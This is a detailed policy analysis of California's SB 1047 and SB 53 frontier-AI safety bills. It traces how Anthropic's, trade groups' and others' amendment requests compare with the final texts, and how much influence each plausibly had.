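SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Both houses passed it, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Wiener wrote SB 53 the following year. Anthropic's full list of requested changes to SB 1047 is public, so readers can check each request against the later text, including those that legislators refused.

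### What the bill required

Anthropic was responding to the July 3, 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). That version defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It required a developer, before training such a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol describing the developer's tests and safeguards. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".

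The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. It also covered other harms of comparable severity. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

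A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would issue safety guidance and receive the developers' paperwork. Each developer would have to certify its compliance every year under penalty of perjury and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The Attorney General could sue for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

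Several parts of the bill were less closely tied to catastrophes. Cloud companies had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Both cloud companies and developers had to publish uniform prices. Other sections protected whistleblowers and set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research.

### From February to July

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, and the Senate amended it five times between March 20 and May 16. The basic design changed little in those months. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March 20 version, already describes duties for developers and for sellers of computing power, a state oversight body and a public computing cluster. Some edits had no legal effect, such as the change from "Systems"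 to "Models" in the title of the April 16 version. The Senate passed the bill in May, 32 to 1.

The Assembly's privacy committee made the bill stricter. According to an Assembly analysis of June 18, the committee's amendments added outside audits starting in 2028. They also ended the "limited duty exemption", which had let a developer skip most of the bill's requirements if it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities in its model. The bill targeted models so advanced that no one yet knew of one, according to the same analysis.

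The July 3 version, printed the day after the Assembly Judiciary Committee passed the bill, made it stricter in some ways and looser in others. In June, legislators wanted developers to get a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor. The July text dropped the accreditation and required only that developers hire an auditor every year. It also narrowed the cyberattack category to attacks for which a model gave precise instructions.

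The whistleblower section grew at the same time. It had protected employees who told the Attorney General that a developer was breaking the bill's safety rules. The new text also protected employees who reported to the Labor Commissioner, and those who warned that any AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. It also required a developer's contractors to set up their own channels for anonymous reports. Three weeks later, Anthropic asked legislators to undo much of this.

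Open-source developers, who publish their models for others to download and modify, had different worries because they can't control what happens to a copy once someone else has it, and because many smaller developers work by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. By July the bill contained several provisions for open-source developers. A person who fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one only after using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The bill also gave the open-source community one of the five seats on the board that would supervise the Frontier Model Division, and it required the division to consult an open-source advisory committee on subjects including tax credits.

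### Anthropic's fifteen requests

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) sent a "support if amended" letter to Buffy Wicks, whose Assembly Appropriations Committee would hear the bill next, with a copy to Wiener. It objected mainly to what it called pre-harm enforcement, which would let the state sue a company over inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so state agencies might well require the wrong ones. It proposed that companies write their own protocols and that the state police their honesty about them. If a company's poor protocol led to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability.

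Anthropic made six main requests and nine that it described as minor. It introduced the minor ones with "such as", so it may have had others. It promised to support the bill if legislators made all the changes, and said it "may or may not" do so if they made only some.

The Appropriations Committee passed the bill on August 15 by 11 votes to 3, with amendments from Wiener. The new text appeared on August 19, and the Assembly amended it once more on August 22. The table compares Anthropic's requests with the final version passed by both houses, as published by the California Legislature. "Adopted" means the text does what Anthropic asked, even if the wording differs. "Partly" means the text does only some of what Anthropic asked, or does it but keeps something substantial that Anthropic wanted to remove. The first six rows are the main requests.

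| Anthropic's request | What the final text does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before any harm occurs, enforce only against missing or ignored protocols, false statements about them, and imminent catastrophic risks | Limits the main civil penalty to violations that cause harm or an imminent threat, but allows injunctions for any violation | Partly |
| Make the quality of a company's protocol a factor in judging whether it took "reasonable care" | Lists this first among four factors | Adopted |
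| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let the Government Operations Agency raise the threshold for covered models | Abolishes the division, but lets the agency move the computing threshold either way and issue safety guidance and audit rules | Partly |
| Drop uniform pricing | Drops it | Adopted |
| Drop customer checks by cloud companies | Keeps them | Refused |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the company's protocol | Still protects warnings about dangerous models even if the employer has broken no law | Refused |
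| Expect less precise and reproducible testing plans | No longer requires specific tests in the protocol before training, but requires records before release that let others replicate the tests | Partly |
| Fix wording that might prevent outside testing of a model that had not yet been tested | Exempts use for "reasonable evaluation" | Adopted |
| Remove criminal penalties and terms such as "perjury" | Replaces the certification under penalty of perjury with a "statement of compliance" | Adopted |
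| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from "critical harm", and delete the catch-all category | Does neither, but exempts products where the safety rules strictly conflict with a federal contract | Refused |
| Have developers publish a redacted protocol and keep a copy for five years, instead of filing documents with the division | Requires publication and a longer period of storage, but developers must also send documents to the Attorney General | Partly |
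| Remove whistleblower requirements that apply to contractors | Contractors no longer need their own reporting channels, but still may not silence or punish whistleblowers | Partly |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Adds a $10 million minimum, without the 10% test | Partly |
| Replace deletion of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) with secure storage as a legal remedy | No longer names deletion, but doesn't mention secure storage | Partly |
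| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report safety incidents | Keeps 72 hours | Refused |

Legislators adopted four of Anthropic's 15 requests, partly adopted seven and refused four. If a partly adopted request counts as half, Anthropic got 7.5 of them, or 50%. The share is the same for the main requests (3 out of 6) and the minor ones (4.5 out of 9).

In a letter to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) judged the amended bill to be "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The table's agreement with this judgment is partly luck, because the score depends on how partly adopted requests are counted. A more generous reader might count the abolition of the division and the publication of protocols as fully adopted, which would raise the score to 57%. Giving no credit for partly adopted requests would lower it to 27%. Weighting all requests equally is also questionable,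 since ending uniform pricing surely mattered less to Anthropic than limiting enforcement.

A better check is to compare individual rows of the table with Anthropic's August letter. In it, Anthropic said the amendments had not addressed customer checks by cloud companies, short deadlines for reporting incidents, or broad whistleblower protections. The table marks all three as refused. Anthropic also wrote that legislators had "substantially narrowed" pre-harm enforcement and moved some of the division's powers to another agency, which fits the two rows marked "partly". The letter doesn't mention the fourth refusal, on the definition of critical harm.

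### Two changes that are hard to score

In the July text, the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty for any violation, but a court could issue an injunction only against a model that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The final text moved that condition from injunctions to civil penalties, which the enforcement row does not show.

Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He pointed out that California courts already grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the bar remained high. Anthropic still saw the injunction power as "a vector for overreach".

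The final bill limited penalties more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic was willing to let the state act against a company that failed to publish a protocol or lied about it, even if no harm followed. Under the final text, the state could seek the main penalty for such conduct only if it caused harm or an imminent threat. The label "partly" therefore covers both this concession, which was larger than Anthropic requested, and another that was smaller.

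Anthropic wanted the fine-tuning threshold to rise with the cost of the original model. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, its formula would have exempted anyone who spent up to $100 million on fine-tuning, compared with $10 million in the bill. But the bill also kept the old test of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and a fine-tuned model had to meet both tests to count as new. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10²⁵ cost $30 million, so the $10 million minimum would exempt nobody whom the computing test did not already exempt. The minimum would start to matter if computing became much cheaper or the agency lowered the computing threshold.

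As a side effect, the same edit narrowed the bill's coverage of fine-tuned models. Under the July text, a copy of a covered model fine-tuned with less computing power than the threshold was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer had to take precautions against harm from it. The final text counts such a copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this leaves many cheaply modified copies outside the bill, even though cheap fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. Neither Anthropic's August letter nor Calvin's overview mentions the gap, which may have been a drafting mistake.

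### How much of this was Anthropic's doing?

The score measures preference attainment, so it can't show that Anthropic caused the changes. Anthropic could have caused them, since it wrote 23 days before the committee acted. But many others were lobbying against the bill in the same weeks, and some had started earlier.

Perjury is a clear example of a widely shared objection. In June, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup accelerator Y Combinator were campaigning against the bill, and opponents warned that it could send developers to jail. Wiener disputed this in an open letter to both organizations on July 1, three weeks before Anthropic asked him to remove the word "perjury." Anthropic may have added pressure, but Wiener already had a good reason to drop a clause he considered harmless and that was causing him political trouble.

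Calvin attributed the removal of the uniform pricing provision to feedback from "startups and larger companies". He said the $10 million threshold was meant to protect open-source development, and that the Frontier Model Division was dropped because stakeholders worried about "excessive institutional overhead". Anthropic could belong to some of these groups, but Calvin didn't name it.

Members of Congress were also pressing for changes. Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote to Wiener on August 7, and Representative Ro Khanna issued a statement on August 13. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited both objections when it urged a veto on August 22. On the day the committee voted, several members wrote to Newsom about their "serious concerns". In a follow-up letter, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had added flexibility and clarity but still found "substantial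 problems" with the bill's basic design.

Cost is another possible explanation for the amendments, because the committee's job is to review what bills would cost. The July version of the bill extended the crime of perjury, so it carried a legislative label for measures that impose work on local governments. The later texts in the California Legislature's record left out the perjury provision and no longer carried the label. The amendments to CalCompute look even more like budget decisions. The July version required the Department of Technology to hire consultants to create the cluster. In the final text, a group of experts would only write a plan for it, and that section would take effect only if the legislature provided money.

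Cost is a weaker explanation for abolishing the Frontier Model Division. The division could have charged developers fees to cover its expenses, and the amended bill still gave its main tasks to a state agency. The match with Anthropic's request is also weaker evidence of the company's influence than it seems. Anthropic suggested giving the power over thresholds to the Government Operations Agency, but the division was already going to be part of that agency, so the agency was the obvious place to put the work.

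Some of the smaller changes are better evidence of Anthropic's influence, because fewer people had reason to ask for them. Anthropic pointed out that training can last several months, so a developer can't list every test in advance. A company that trains such models would notice this problem sooner than a chamber of commerce would. The amended bill required the detailed record of tests before release instead of before training. Calvin gave a similar explanation for the change, that testing "can be an iterative process".

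The wording on outside testing is another such case. In July the bill required a developer to assess a model before "using" it, which could have barred the tests needed for the assessment. The final text exempts training and reasonable evaluation. Calvin didn't include this correction in his overview, and it is the kind of detail a company finds when its lawyers and engineers read a bill together. Still, other developers could have found it, and many legislators would fix such a mistake for anyone who pointed it out.

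The factors for judging reasonable care partly match Anthropic's request. Anthropic asked for a clause that made the quality of a company's protocol relevant, and the final text has one. But the July version already required the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions that considered "the rigor and quality" of the protocol. Once the division was removed, that idea had to go elsewhere in the bill. Anthropic may have persuaded Wiener to put it directly into the law, but Anthropic didn't introduce it.

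The broader switch from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" wasn't one of the fifteen requests, but Anthropic had criticized the old standard as overly prescriptive and used the new phrase in its request about protocols. Because "reasonable care" is also the most common standard in negligence law, as Calvin noted, the shared wording is only weak evidence of where Wiener got it.

By the grades in the previous section, the evidence is weak for perjury and pricing and moderate for the testing changes. The evidence for the package as a whole is stronger, because Wiener acknowledged a connection. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) reports that he told TechCrunch "we accepted a number of very reasonable amendments proposed" and said he believed he had addressed the core concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry". Pluribus News'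 *AI 'doomsday' bill survives crucial Calif. test* reports that he accepted some but not all of Anthropic's amendments. These reports and the number of specific matches make it very likely that Anthropic's letter affected the text, but they don't show which clauses would have been different without it.

### What each side had to gain from its account

Senator Scott Wiener's acknowledgment deserves less weight than an admission against his interests would. He needed votes in the Assembly and then the governor's signature, and opponents were calling his bill a threat to California's AI industry. Crediting a leading AI company helped him show that a serious developer could accept the bill. His statement also mentioned earlier changes for open-source developers, another group whose opposition was hurting the bill. After the Assembly vote, his office called the bill a "light touch, commonsense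 measure" that codified promises the largest AI companies had already made.

He also had to avoid seeming to have given critics everything they wanted. Fortune (2024) reported that he said the new language did not concede every issue they had raised, and the table supports this claim.

Calvin had similar reasons to describe the bill as moderate, but fewer reasons to credit Anthropic. His organization had sponsored the bill as a safety measure, and a claim that one of the regulated companies had rewritten it would have embarrassed the organization. He instead thanked "industry, academic, and open-source stakeholders." Sharing the credit may be accurate, since several groups did ask for the same things, but one would also expect it from a sponsor who wanted to keep a broad coalition together.

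His overview is useful but needs checking against the text. For example, it lists officials' power to release whistleblower reports publicly as one of the August changes, but the July version already contained that power. The August amendments restricted it by adding a duty to remove confidential or dangerous information first.

Anthropic sent its August letter to the governor, who could still veto the bill and whose administration would carry it out if he signed. The company had an interest in showing that its suggestions had improved the bill, and also in stressing what remained unsatisfactory, because it wanted officials to use their powers sparingly. The word "halfway" served both purposes, but the comparison with the bill's text suggests it was a fair description.

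### August changes that Anthropic had not requested

Several amendments made the bill stricter and are hard to explain as concessions to any AI company. The most important concerned audits. Under the July version, audits would have begun in 2028, and the state would have issued only guidance on how to conduct them. The final text moved the start to January 1, 2026, and required the Government Operations Agency to write binding rules for auditors. It also required developers to publish redacted audit reports and allowed civil penalties against auditors who knowingly made material misrepresentations.

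Calvin said the binding rules were meant to protect the integrity and independence of audits. He didn't mention that audits would start two years earlier, a substantial change for a company that has to comply. Under the new dates, developers could have faced a full year of audits before the rules existed, because the agency had until January 1, 2027, to issue the first ones.

Anthropic had not asked for any of this, and in August the audit rules were one of its main complaints. It worried that auditors would have to judge whether a company had taken "reasonable care", and that this vague question could bring back some of the pre-harm enforcement it had opposed. It accepted that the system could work well if the agency implemented it carefully.

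The amendments abolished the division but kept the Board of Frontier Models, which was to have supervised it, and expanded the board from five members to nine. Some of the new seats were for experts in AI safety, weapons and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The board would approve the agency's rules and guidance before they took effect. Anthropic had wanted less state oversight of technical standards, so a larger, more specialized board was at best a mixed result for it.

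The July bill did not hold developers responsible for harm caused by information that was publicly accessible elsewhere. Another amendment limited this exception to information that an ordinary person could reasonably get. Calvin gave the example of a model that combined obscure virology papers into instructions for a biological weapon. Each paper might be public, but only an expert could put them together.

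These additions suggest that supporters of the bill were also bargaining. Without the division, the state would have been less able to check what developers wrote in their protocols, and published documents and stronger audits could partly make up for that. Calvin describes publication as a consequence of the division's removal. The stronger audits were plausibly added in exchange for the removal, but no public document shows that anyone agreed to this.

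Open-source developers had mixed results too. The July definition had referred to "a covered model", but the final text required a developer to be able to shut down only the covered models it controlled. This matters a great deal to a company that publishes its models, because it can't switch off copies on other people's computers. Anthropic hadn't requested the change, and Calvin left it out of his overview. But the amendments also removed the open-source advisory committee along with the Frontier Model Division. A coder who read only the sponsors' summary would have recorded the gains for open-source developers and missed the loss of the committee.

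### The veto

The amendments won over very few opponents. On August 21, the day Anthropic sent its qualified approval, OpenAI came out against the bill and argued that regulation should be left to the federal government. Google and Meta had written to Wiener with concerns, and Meta warned that the bill would make California a less favorable place to develop AI, as Reuters reported in ThePrint. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to Assembly members on August 23 for a coalition of business groups, said that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill.

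Anthropic had offered a list of changes that would earn its support, but these groups mostly objected to having a state law of this kind at all. Even if Wiener weakened the bill, they might still oppose it.

Even Anthropic did not give the full support it had offered in July. It told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain. This was consistent with its letter to Wicks, since legislators had made only some of the changes it had requested. They had dropped the Frontier Model Division and narrowed the main penalty, but did not get an endorsement in return.

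The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to the changes 30 to 9 the next day, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The law firm Foley (2024) singled out his concern about which models the bill covered. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

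None of Anthropic's fifteen requests would have resolved this objection. Anthropic accepted the $100 million threshold and wanted the state to have the power to raise it, which would have left even more models outside the law. If Newsom's stated reason was his real one, the August bargaining didn't address the part of the bill that led to the veto. But he may have had other reasons. A governor can choose the most presentable argument for a decision, and companies and members of Congress had been urging him to reject the bill for weeks.

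The following year, Wiener told a legislative committee that the veto message had also set up a working group on frontier models and that he used parts of its report in SB 53, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. Some of the old requests came up again with SB 53. In 2024, legislators had refused to remove contractors entirely from the whistleblower protections, but a California State Assembly analysis from September 2025 lists the removal of contractors among the amendments to SB 53.

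## California's SB 53: amendments that no one has claimed

SB 53 began in January 2025 with only two parts of SB 1047. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described them in April as planning for a public computing cluster for research and protections for whistleblowers who worked on certain large AI models. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 in May. By mid-July it had become a full safety bill, and by early September it had lost many of its new provisions. Nobody involved has said who asked for the cuts.

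### The expansion in July

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Their final report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose how they manage severe risks, that the state collect reports of serious incidents, and that whistleblower laws cover some dangers even when no law is broken. It also argued at length for independent evaluation of AI models. It did not seriously discuss legal liability, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

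Wiener rewrote SB 53 around this report on July 8. The new text required the largest developers to publish a safety protocol, publish a transparency report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. In a letter supporting the bill, its sponsors matched its main parts to four of the report's recommendations. Wiener called the text "a working draft" and invited anyone with feedback to contact his office, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. He also wrote to several AI companies to ask for suggestions.

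The Assembly's privacy committee then made the bill stricter, despite what Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) called "renewed tech objections". The July 16 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives a reason for nearly every major amendment. The committee added yearly independent audits because the working group had argued for outside evaluation, and delayed them until 2030 because few qualified auditors existed. It added a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that threatened lives because New York's RAISE Act had a shorter deadline than SB 53.

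The committee also limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in yearly revenue, a figure it took from a transparency proposal Anthropic had published nine days earlier. Its analysis justified this by citing the working group's doubts about using computing power alone as a threshold. But the working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on developer size, so its report supports looking beyond computing power but not using revenue.

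The analysis doesn't explain one amendment, and the summary of the amendments doesn't mention it. The bill defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The committee's markup lowers the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50, which makes the bill stricter because smaller disasters count. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organization that investigated the bill, dates this change to September 5, but the July markup already contains it, and an analysis of the September 2 text uses the lower number.

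The Public Press does supply a likely source for the change. At a committee hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, told Wiener, "I don't know where you'd get a hundred?" and suggested that they keep discussing it. Her committee's amendments then halved the number. This is better evidence than exists for any of the later cuts, because a named legislator publicly objected to a particular number and had the power to change it.

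### Two rounds of cuts

The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill on August 29 with amendments that removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Saving the state money is a weak explanation for either change. Developers would have paid for the audits, which were more than four years away, and the state would have received only a short summary of each. The Department of Justice's cost estimate covered incident reports, investigations and enforcement, and did not list audits separately.

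The second round of amendments, made on the Assembly floor on September 5, changed far more of the text. The July version protected employees, contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members who reported dangers. The final version protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

The definition of those incidents narrowed too. In July, the bill required developers to report any theft of a model's weights or unauthorized access to them, but the final text requires a report only if death or bodily injury results. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that an earlier warning matters because someone with full control of a stolen model can train away its safeguards.

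The September 11 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection includes all these cuts in its list of thirteen and attributes the narrowing to "opposition concerns". The list omits at least one cut. The July text also counted it as an incident when a model first crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds, but the final definition does not.

The list also oversimplifies one change. The top fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, but the July text reserved the $10 million fine for a company that, for at least the second time, knowingly broke the law in a way that risked death, serious injury or catastrophe. The maximum for a first such violation was already $1 million. Lesser violations carried maximums of $100,000 or $10,000, and a company had 30 days to correct a first minor one without penalty. The final law has no grace period and sets a single maximum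 of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity. This lowered the maximum for the worst repeat violations but raised it for lesser ones. The maximum for publishing a document late, for example, rose from $10,000 to $1 million.

The September 5 amendments also brought some developers back under the bill's requirements. The September 2 text applied its main duties only to companies above the revenue threshold. The final text requires any company that trains a frontier model, whatever its revenue, to publish a basic transparency report and report critical incidents. The committee listed this as a narrowing because smaller companies have lighter duties than large ones, but it expanded the bill's coverage compared with the September 2 text.

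### What the senator's office would say

When the Public Press interviewed Wiener on September 17, he said he couldn't recall many of the details. The news organization then asked his staff why the bill had changed and who had worked on individual edits. A spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions."

Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, gave more detail about who had been consulted. He said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, a list that covers almost everyone with an interest in the bill. He also said that Anthropic had given technical assistance and that Wiener had held discussions with TechNet, a trade group for technology companies.

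The reporter then requested records, and the San Francisco Public Press received an archive of letters that dozens of companies and organizations had sent to legislative committees. The Senate Rules Committee withheld any direct communication with Wiener or his staff under an exemption for legislators' correspondence in the state's Legislative Open Records Act. The exemption allows the legislature to withhold such records but does not require it to. Wiener did not respond to a records request, according to a later article by the San Francisco Public Press (2026).

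Encode, an AI policy group that co-sponsored the bill, gave a fuller answer about whistleblowers. Encode's Sunny Gandhi said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm they might suffer if too many people could reveal inside information. Gandhi added that Encode took the companies' worries about trade secrets seriously. This was awkward for a sponsor to admit, so it is good evidence that companies lobbied for narrower protection. But Gandhi named no company and did not say that any of them had written the new definition.

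According to the committee, SB 53 protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law's disclosure rules. That is a high bar, but it covers warnings made before any harm occurs, even if they turn out to be wrong. The Public Press therefore goes too far when it reports that an employee who warns of danger before anyone is hurt has almost no protection unless they correctly predict a catastrophe. The harm requirement applies to most of the incidents that companies must report, not to employees' warnings.

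### The trade groups' July letter

Most of the registered opposition came from trade groups. A coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet responded to the July 8 version with an "oppose unless amended" letter, which the privacy committee's July analysis quotes at length. The letter is specific enough to check against the final text, and the table does this for its twelve clearest requests, using the same labels as the table for SB 1047.

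| The coalition's request in July | What the final text does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Don't let the Attorney General redefine who is covered | Has the Department of Technology send the legislature recommendations each year | Adopted |
| Stop requiring safety protocols "in specific detail" | Requires a description of the developer's approach | Adopted |
| Accept existing model cards (the documents developers publish with a model), with a summary of tests and outside evaluation | Accepts them, and asks large developers for similar summaries | Adopted |
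| Don't define contractors as employees | Removes contractors from the protections | Adopted |
| Unify three overlapping definitions of risk | Folds one of them into another | Partly |
| Leave six subjects out of "catastrophic risk" | Leaves out three | Partly |
| Punish only intentional or reckless false statements | Exempts reasonable statements made in good faith | Partly |
| Allow for investigations that take more than 15 days | Keeps the deadline but lets developers amend their reports | Partly |
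| Regulate by risk instead of developer size | Keeps a revenue threshold, now higher | Refused |
| Don't hold original developers responsible for other people's modifications | Adds no such rule | Refused |
| Let developers redact other confidential information | Keeps the same grounds for redaction | Refused |
| Give companies 60 days to correct violations | Gives no grace period | Refused |

The sixth row is the most informative. The coalition wanted the definition to exclude blackmail, theft by deception, publicly available data, "nonmaterial contribution", cyber threats, and "federation operation", probably a slip for federal operations. The final text excludes information available elsewhere, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and lawful activity of the federal government. It still covers extortion, theft and cyberattacks. The coalition also objected that the definition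 covered both a "single incident" and a "scheme, or course of conduct", and the final text refers only to "a single incident".

Few people would independently choose these edits, and the coalition asked for them weeks before they appeared. In its September letter, the coalition thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" and specifically for reducing the detail required in safety protocols. Together with the committee's remark about opposition concerns and Wiener's discussions with TechNet, this is good evidence that the coalition shaped the final definitions. By the grades used for SB 1047, the evidence is moderate for the individual clauses and close to strong for the group, because no public document connects the letter to the drafting.

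The change to the contractor clause only partly matches the coalition's request. The coalition objected to calling contractors employees because this could cause confusion about their legal status. It suggested the term "covered person" to include both employees and contractors. The September text adopted a similar term, "covered employee", but left contractors out altogether, which went further than the coalition had asked in writing. Either the coalition asked for more in private, or someone else wanted contractors removed.

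The coalition's letter does not explain the cuts that drew the most attention. It responded to the July 8 text, which had no audits, so it could not have included a request to remove them. Nor did it include a request for a lower maximum fine, since the July 8 text left the amount blank. The coalition criticized the incident rules as vague, but the quoted passages do not specifically mention stolen weights. The coalition also wanted the bill to cover dangerous models from small companies, and raising the revenue threshold moved the law further from that position.

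Other opponents could have sought those changes. The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade group, wrote to the Appropriations Committee on August 21 to oppose the bill, eight days before the committee removed the audits. The timing makes the alliance a possible source of that change, but several other groups were also lobbying. According to Transformer, companies were complaining mostly in Wiener's office, which would explain why there are few public records from this period.

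### The governor's office and OpenAI

The governor's office had the most power over the final text, because Newsom could veto the bill and had vetoed the last one. Mebust confirmed that the office took part in the discussions. The September 5 text contains some circumstantial evidence of its influence. Before then, the bill required developers to report incidents to the Attorney General, who is elected separately and does not answer to the governor. It also let the Attorney General change the definition of a large developer. The new text sent incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services and assigned the yearly review of definitions to the Department of Technology, both part of the governor's administration.

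A governor's staff might well ask for this change, but others also had reasons to want it. The trade groups had objected to the Attorney General's power, and the privacy committee had asked in July whether the Attorney General could respond fast enough to an emergency. The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, had said it would need extra money to do the work.

Another September addition resembles a request OpenAI made directly to Newsom. On August 11, the company asked him to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The July text had no such provision. The final law lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that developers can follow instead, provided those standards are at least as strict. This addition is not on the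 committee's list of thirteen changes.

The clause matches the general idea of OpenAI's request but not its terms. The law does not recognize the EU code, and the list of things the office can designate does not include voluntary agreements with federal agencies. The coalition had also suggested in July that the bill anticipate national or international benchmarks. The evidence that OpenAI influenced this clause is therefore moderate at best. If it did, it probably did so through the governor's office, where it sent the request.

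Anthropic's part is harder to assess because "technical assistance" could mean anything from correcting a definition to drafting a section. The company hired a Sacramento lobbying firm, and the San Francisco Public Press reports that it spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill. California's lobbying forms don't divide a client's payments by bill, so some of that money may have gone to other work. Anthropic was not among the bill's registered supporters in July. It endorsed the bill on September 8, three days after the rewrite, and KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025) reported that it was the first large AI company to do so. The timing doesn't show whether its support was a response to the changes or part of a bargain over them.

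### What Anthropic was refused in 2024

Legislators refused four of Anthropic's requests on SB 1047 and only partly adopted its request about contractors. SB 53 is closer to Anthropic's position on all five.

| Anthropic's 2024 request | SB 53 as passed | When the wording appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Allows 15 days, but 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 15 days on July 8, 24 hours on July 17 |
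| Drop customer checks by cloud companies | Has none | Absent from the July text |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations, and delete the catch-all category of harm | Excludes lawful federal activity and has no catch-all | No catch-all in July; federal exclusion in September |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements or breaches of the company's protocol | Still protects warnings about other dangers, but for fewer employees | September 5 |
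| Remove whistleblower requirements that apply to contractors | Leaves contractors out | September 5 |

The resemblance goes beyond these rows. SB 53 is built on Anthropic's main proposal from 2024, that a large developer should write and publish its own safety framework and be subject to fines for lying about it or failing to follow it. Developers may redact what they publish but must keep the originals for five years, as Anthropic had also suggested. The five-year period was already in the July 8 text.

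One possible explanation is delayed influence. Wiener wrote both bills and had Anthropic's 2024 letter, so he could have used it as a guide to what a major developer would accept. The best evidence is the 15-day deadline, because both of the obvious American models, SB 1047 and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature had passed in June, used 72 hours. But the 15 days could have come from elsewhere. The EU's AI Act generally gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and US drug makers have 15 days to report serious unexpected side effects. The privacy committee says SB 53 drew on the EU law, and the working group modeled its incident reporting on systems in other industries. The match is therefore moderate evidence of Anthropic's influence.

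The working group's advice explains the July design better than Anthropic's letter does. Newsom had commissioned the group's report, and Wiener and the sponsors cited it constantly. Its central recommendation was transparency, so the bill might have looked much the same if Anthropic had written to no one. Anthropic's letter of support tied the bill to the working group's "trust but verify" principle. But the report's passages on incident reporting that the committee quotes don't give a deadline, so they can't explain the choice of 15 days.

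The report can't explain the later cuts, because many of them went against it. Legislators removed the audits, although the working group had argued for independent evaluation. They excluded contractors, whom the group had recommended protecting, according to the San Francisco Public Press. They raised a company-size threshold fivefold after the group had cautioned against using such thresholds. The group had wanted a way to update the definitions quickly, but the final law allows only recommendations that the legislature may ignore.

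Fear of a second veto could explain both the expansion and the cuts. Wiener had good reason to build the bill on the governor's report, and then to accept whatever the governor's office wanted before the final vote. But if he had only been trying to satisfy the veto message, he would have changed the bill differently, because SB 53 addressed neither of the message's main objections. The bill still covered only the largest models, with the same computing threshold and a new revenue test, and it still did not depend on how a model was used. If the threat of a veto led to the September changes, Newsom's office must have raised other concerns in private.

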